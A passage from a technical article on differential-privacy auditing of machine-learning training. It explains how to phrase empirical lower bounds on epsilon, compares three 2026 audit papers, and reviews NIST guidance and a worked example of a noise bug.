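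This is partly because the standard procedure is cautious. For δ = 0, an auditor who had decided beforehand to count correct guesses over both datasets together could report a bound of 1.05 after 10 correct guesses out of 10. But here the attack was right 8 times out of 10, and random guessing would do at least that well 5.5% of the time, so the bound is zero by that method too.

For the small audit, the data support this wording:

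> The attack guessed correctly in 8 of 10 runs. With five runs per dataset, our method cannot give a lower bound above zero at 95% confidence, so the audit neither supports nor contradicts the claimed epsilon of 8.

These results do not support "we found no leakage at 95% confidence", because the audit would have returned zero even for an algorithm that publishes its data. They also do not support "the measured epsilon is 1.4", because the confidence limits on the two rates are consistent with any epsilon from 0 to 5.3 for this attack alone. "The model passed a privacy audit" is the worst choice, because no model could have failed this audit.

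For the larger audit, the auditor can write:

> At 95% confidence, the training program's epsilon is at least 1.88 at δ = 10^(−5). With 200 runs per dataset, the lower bound could not have exceeded 3.98, so this audit could not have refuted the claimed epsilon of 8.

The audit's value of 1.88 is a lower bound on epsilon, and a stronger attack or more runs could raise it much closer to the proven value of 8. The auditor should therefore not write that epsilon "is 1.88", that the audit "confirms" a value of 8, or that the program is four times as private as its proof implies.

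### How three audits from 2026 compare

| Item | Fatima and colleagues | Aketi and colleagues | Modi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between datasets | One connection | One user | One record |
| Runs per dataset behind the main bounds | 2,000 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Threshold | Chosen on separate outputs | Chosen on a separate calibration split | Chosen on the same scores; held-out versions in an appendix |
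| Correction for several canaries | None for the largest of 30 | For 5 canaries, but not for 8 attacks | Not needed for the main single-canary audits |
| Assumed curve | None | None | Gaussian; direct versions in an appendix |
| Ceiling printed | Yes | No | No |
| Counts in the results tables | No | No | No |

Fatima and colleagues come closest to meeting the checklist. They print the raw estimate beside each bound, even when the estimate is infinite, and explain the ceiling. Their main weakness is that they plot the largest of 30 bounds. They call it an empirical summary and note that only the individual bounds are valid, but a reader could easily mistake it for a 95% bound. For randomised response at a true epsilon of 5, the largest bound was 5.024. That bound would fall to roughly 4.7 if the error probability had to cover all 30 connections.

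Aketi and colleagues handle multiple canaries more carefully and explain what their correction covers. A missing correction for eight attacks probably matters little with a million trials. However, the paper gives two different bounds for what seems to be the same audit, the passive attack on a collection of tweets. The bound is 0.252 in the main text and 0.475 in the appendix, with the same type of candidate texts and the same number of trials. A different draw of canaries could explain the difference, and a reader could check this with the counts for each canary.

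Modi and colleagues use the least rigorous method for their main results, but they disclose this and publish the alternatives, including a formal bound. For the blank image among handwritten digits, the main bound is 3.71, while seven other calculations from the same 400 models give values between 0.07 and 2.71.

The ceiling also suggests that a table in the paper's appendix is mislabelled. For one attack on the filtered algorithm, the direct bounds are 2.785, 3.493 and 3.903 in the columns for 25%, 50% and 75%. The paper describes these percentages as the share of models held out to choose the threshold. But the three bounds equal the ceilings for 50, 100 and 150 runs per dataset, if each error rate has its own 95% limit. The percentages therefore seem to be the share of models used to compute the bound. The match also implies that the limits were set separately at 95%, in which case the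 union bound guarantees only 90% confidence overall.

### Official guidance

Near and colleagues wrote the NIST guidelines to help practitioners of all backgrounds think about differentially private software. They arrange the factors to consider in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describe common pitfalls, called privacy hazards. In its announcement, NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database. No number of failed attacks could support that promise. The guidelines cover the evaluation of such claims in general, so an auditor who cites them still has to justify the number of runs and the confidence level.

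In a blog post on why testing often misses privacy bugs, NIST compares ten outputs from a correct program with ten from a faulty one. The true answer is 2,000 and the intended epsilon is 1. The correct program adds noise with scale 2, and the faulty one adds noise with scale 1. (The post gives the faulty program's guarantee as ε/2, but halving the noise doubles epsilon, to 2.)

A standard audit with ten runs per dataset could not expose this bug, because the highest lower bound on ε it can report is 0.81, and the program claims an ε of 1. The faulty program adds half the Laplace noise it needs when one person can change the answer by 2. A good attack on it has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 6.8%. In 100 runs per dataset, the attack would typically produce 50 true positives and 7 false positives, for a lower bound of 1.05, which is barely enough to contradict the claim.

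In a 2026 IEEE conference paper, Gomez and colleagues propose reporting guarantees in GDP form. Developers would calculate μ with a numerical privacy accountant and publish it as the main statement of the guarantee. The proposal concerns proofs, not experiments, but it would help auditors with few runs, because refuting a false claim about μ takes fewer runs than refuting the matching claim about epsilon.
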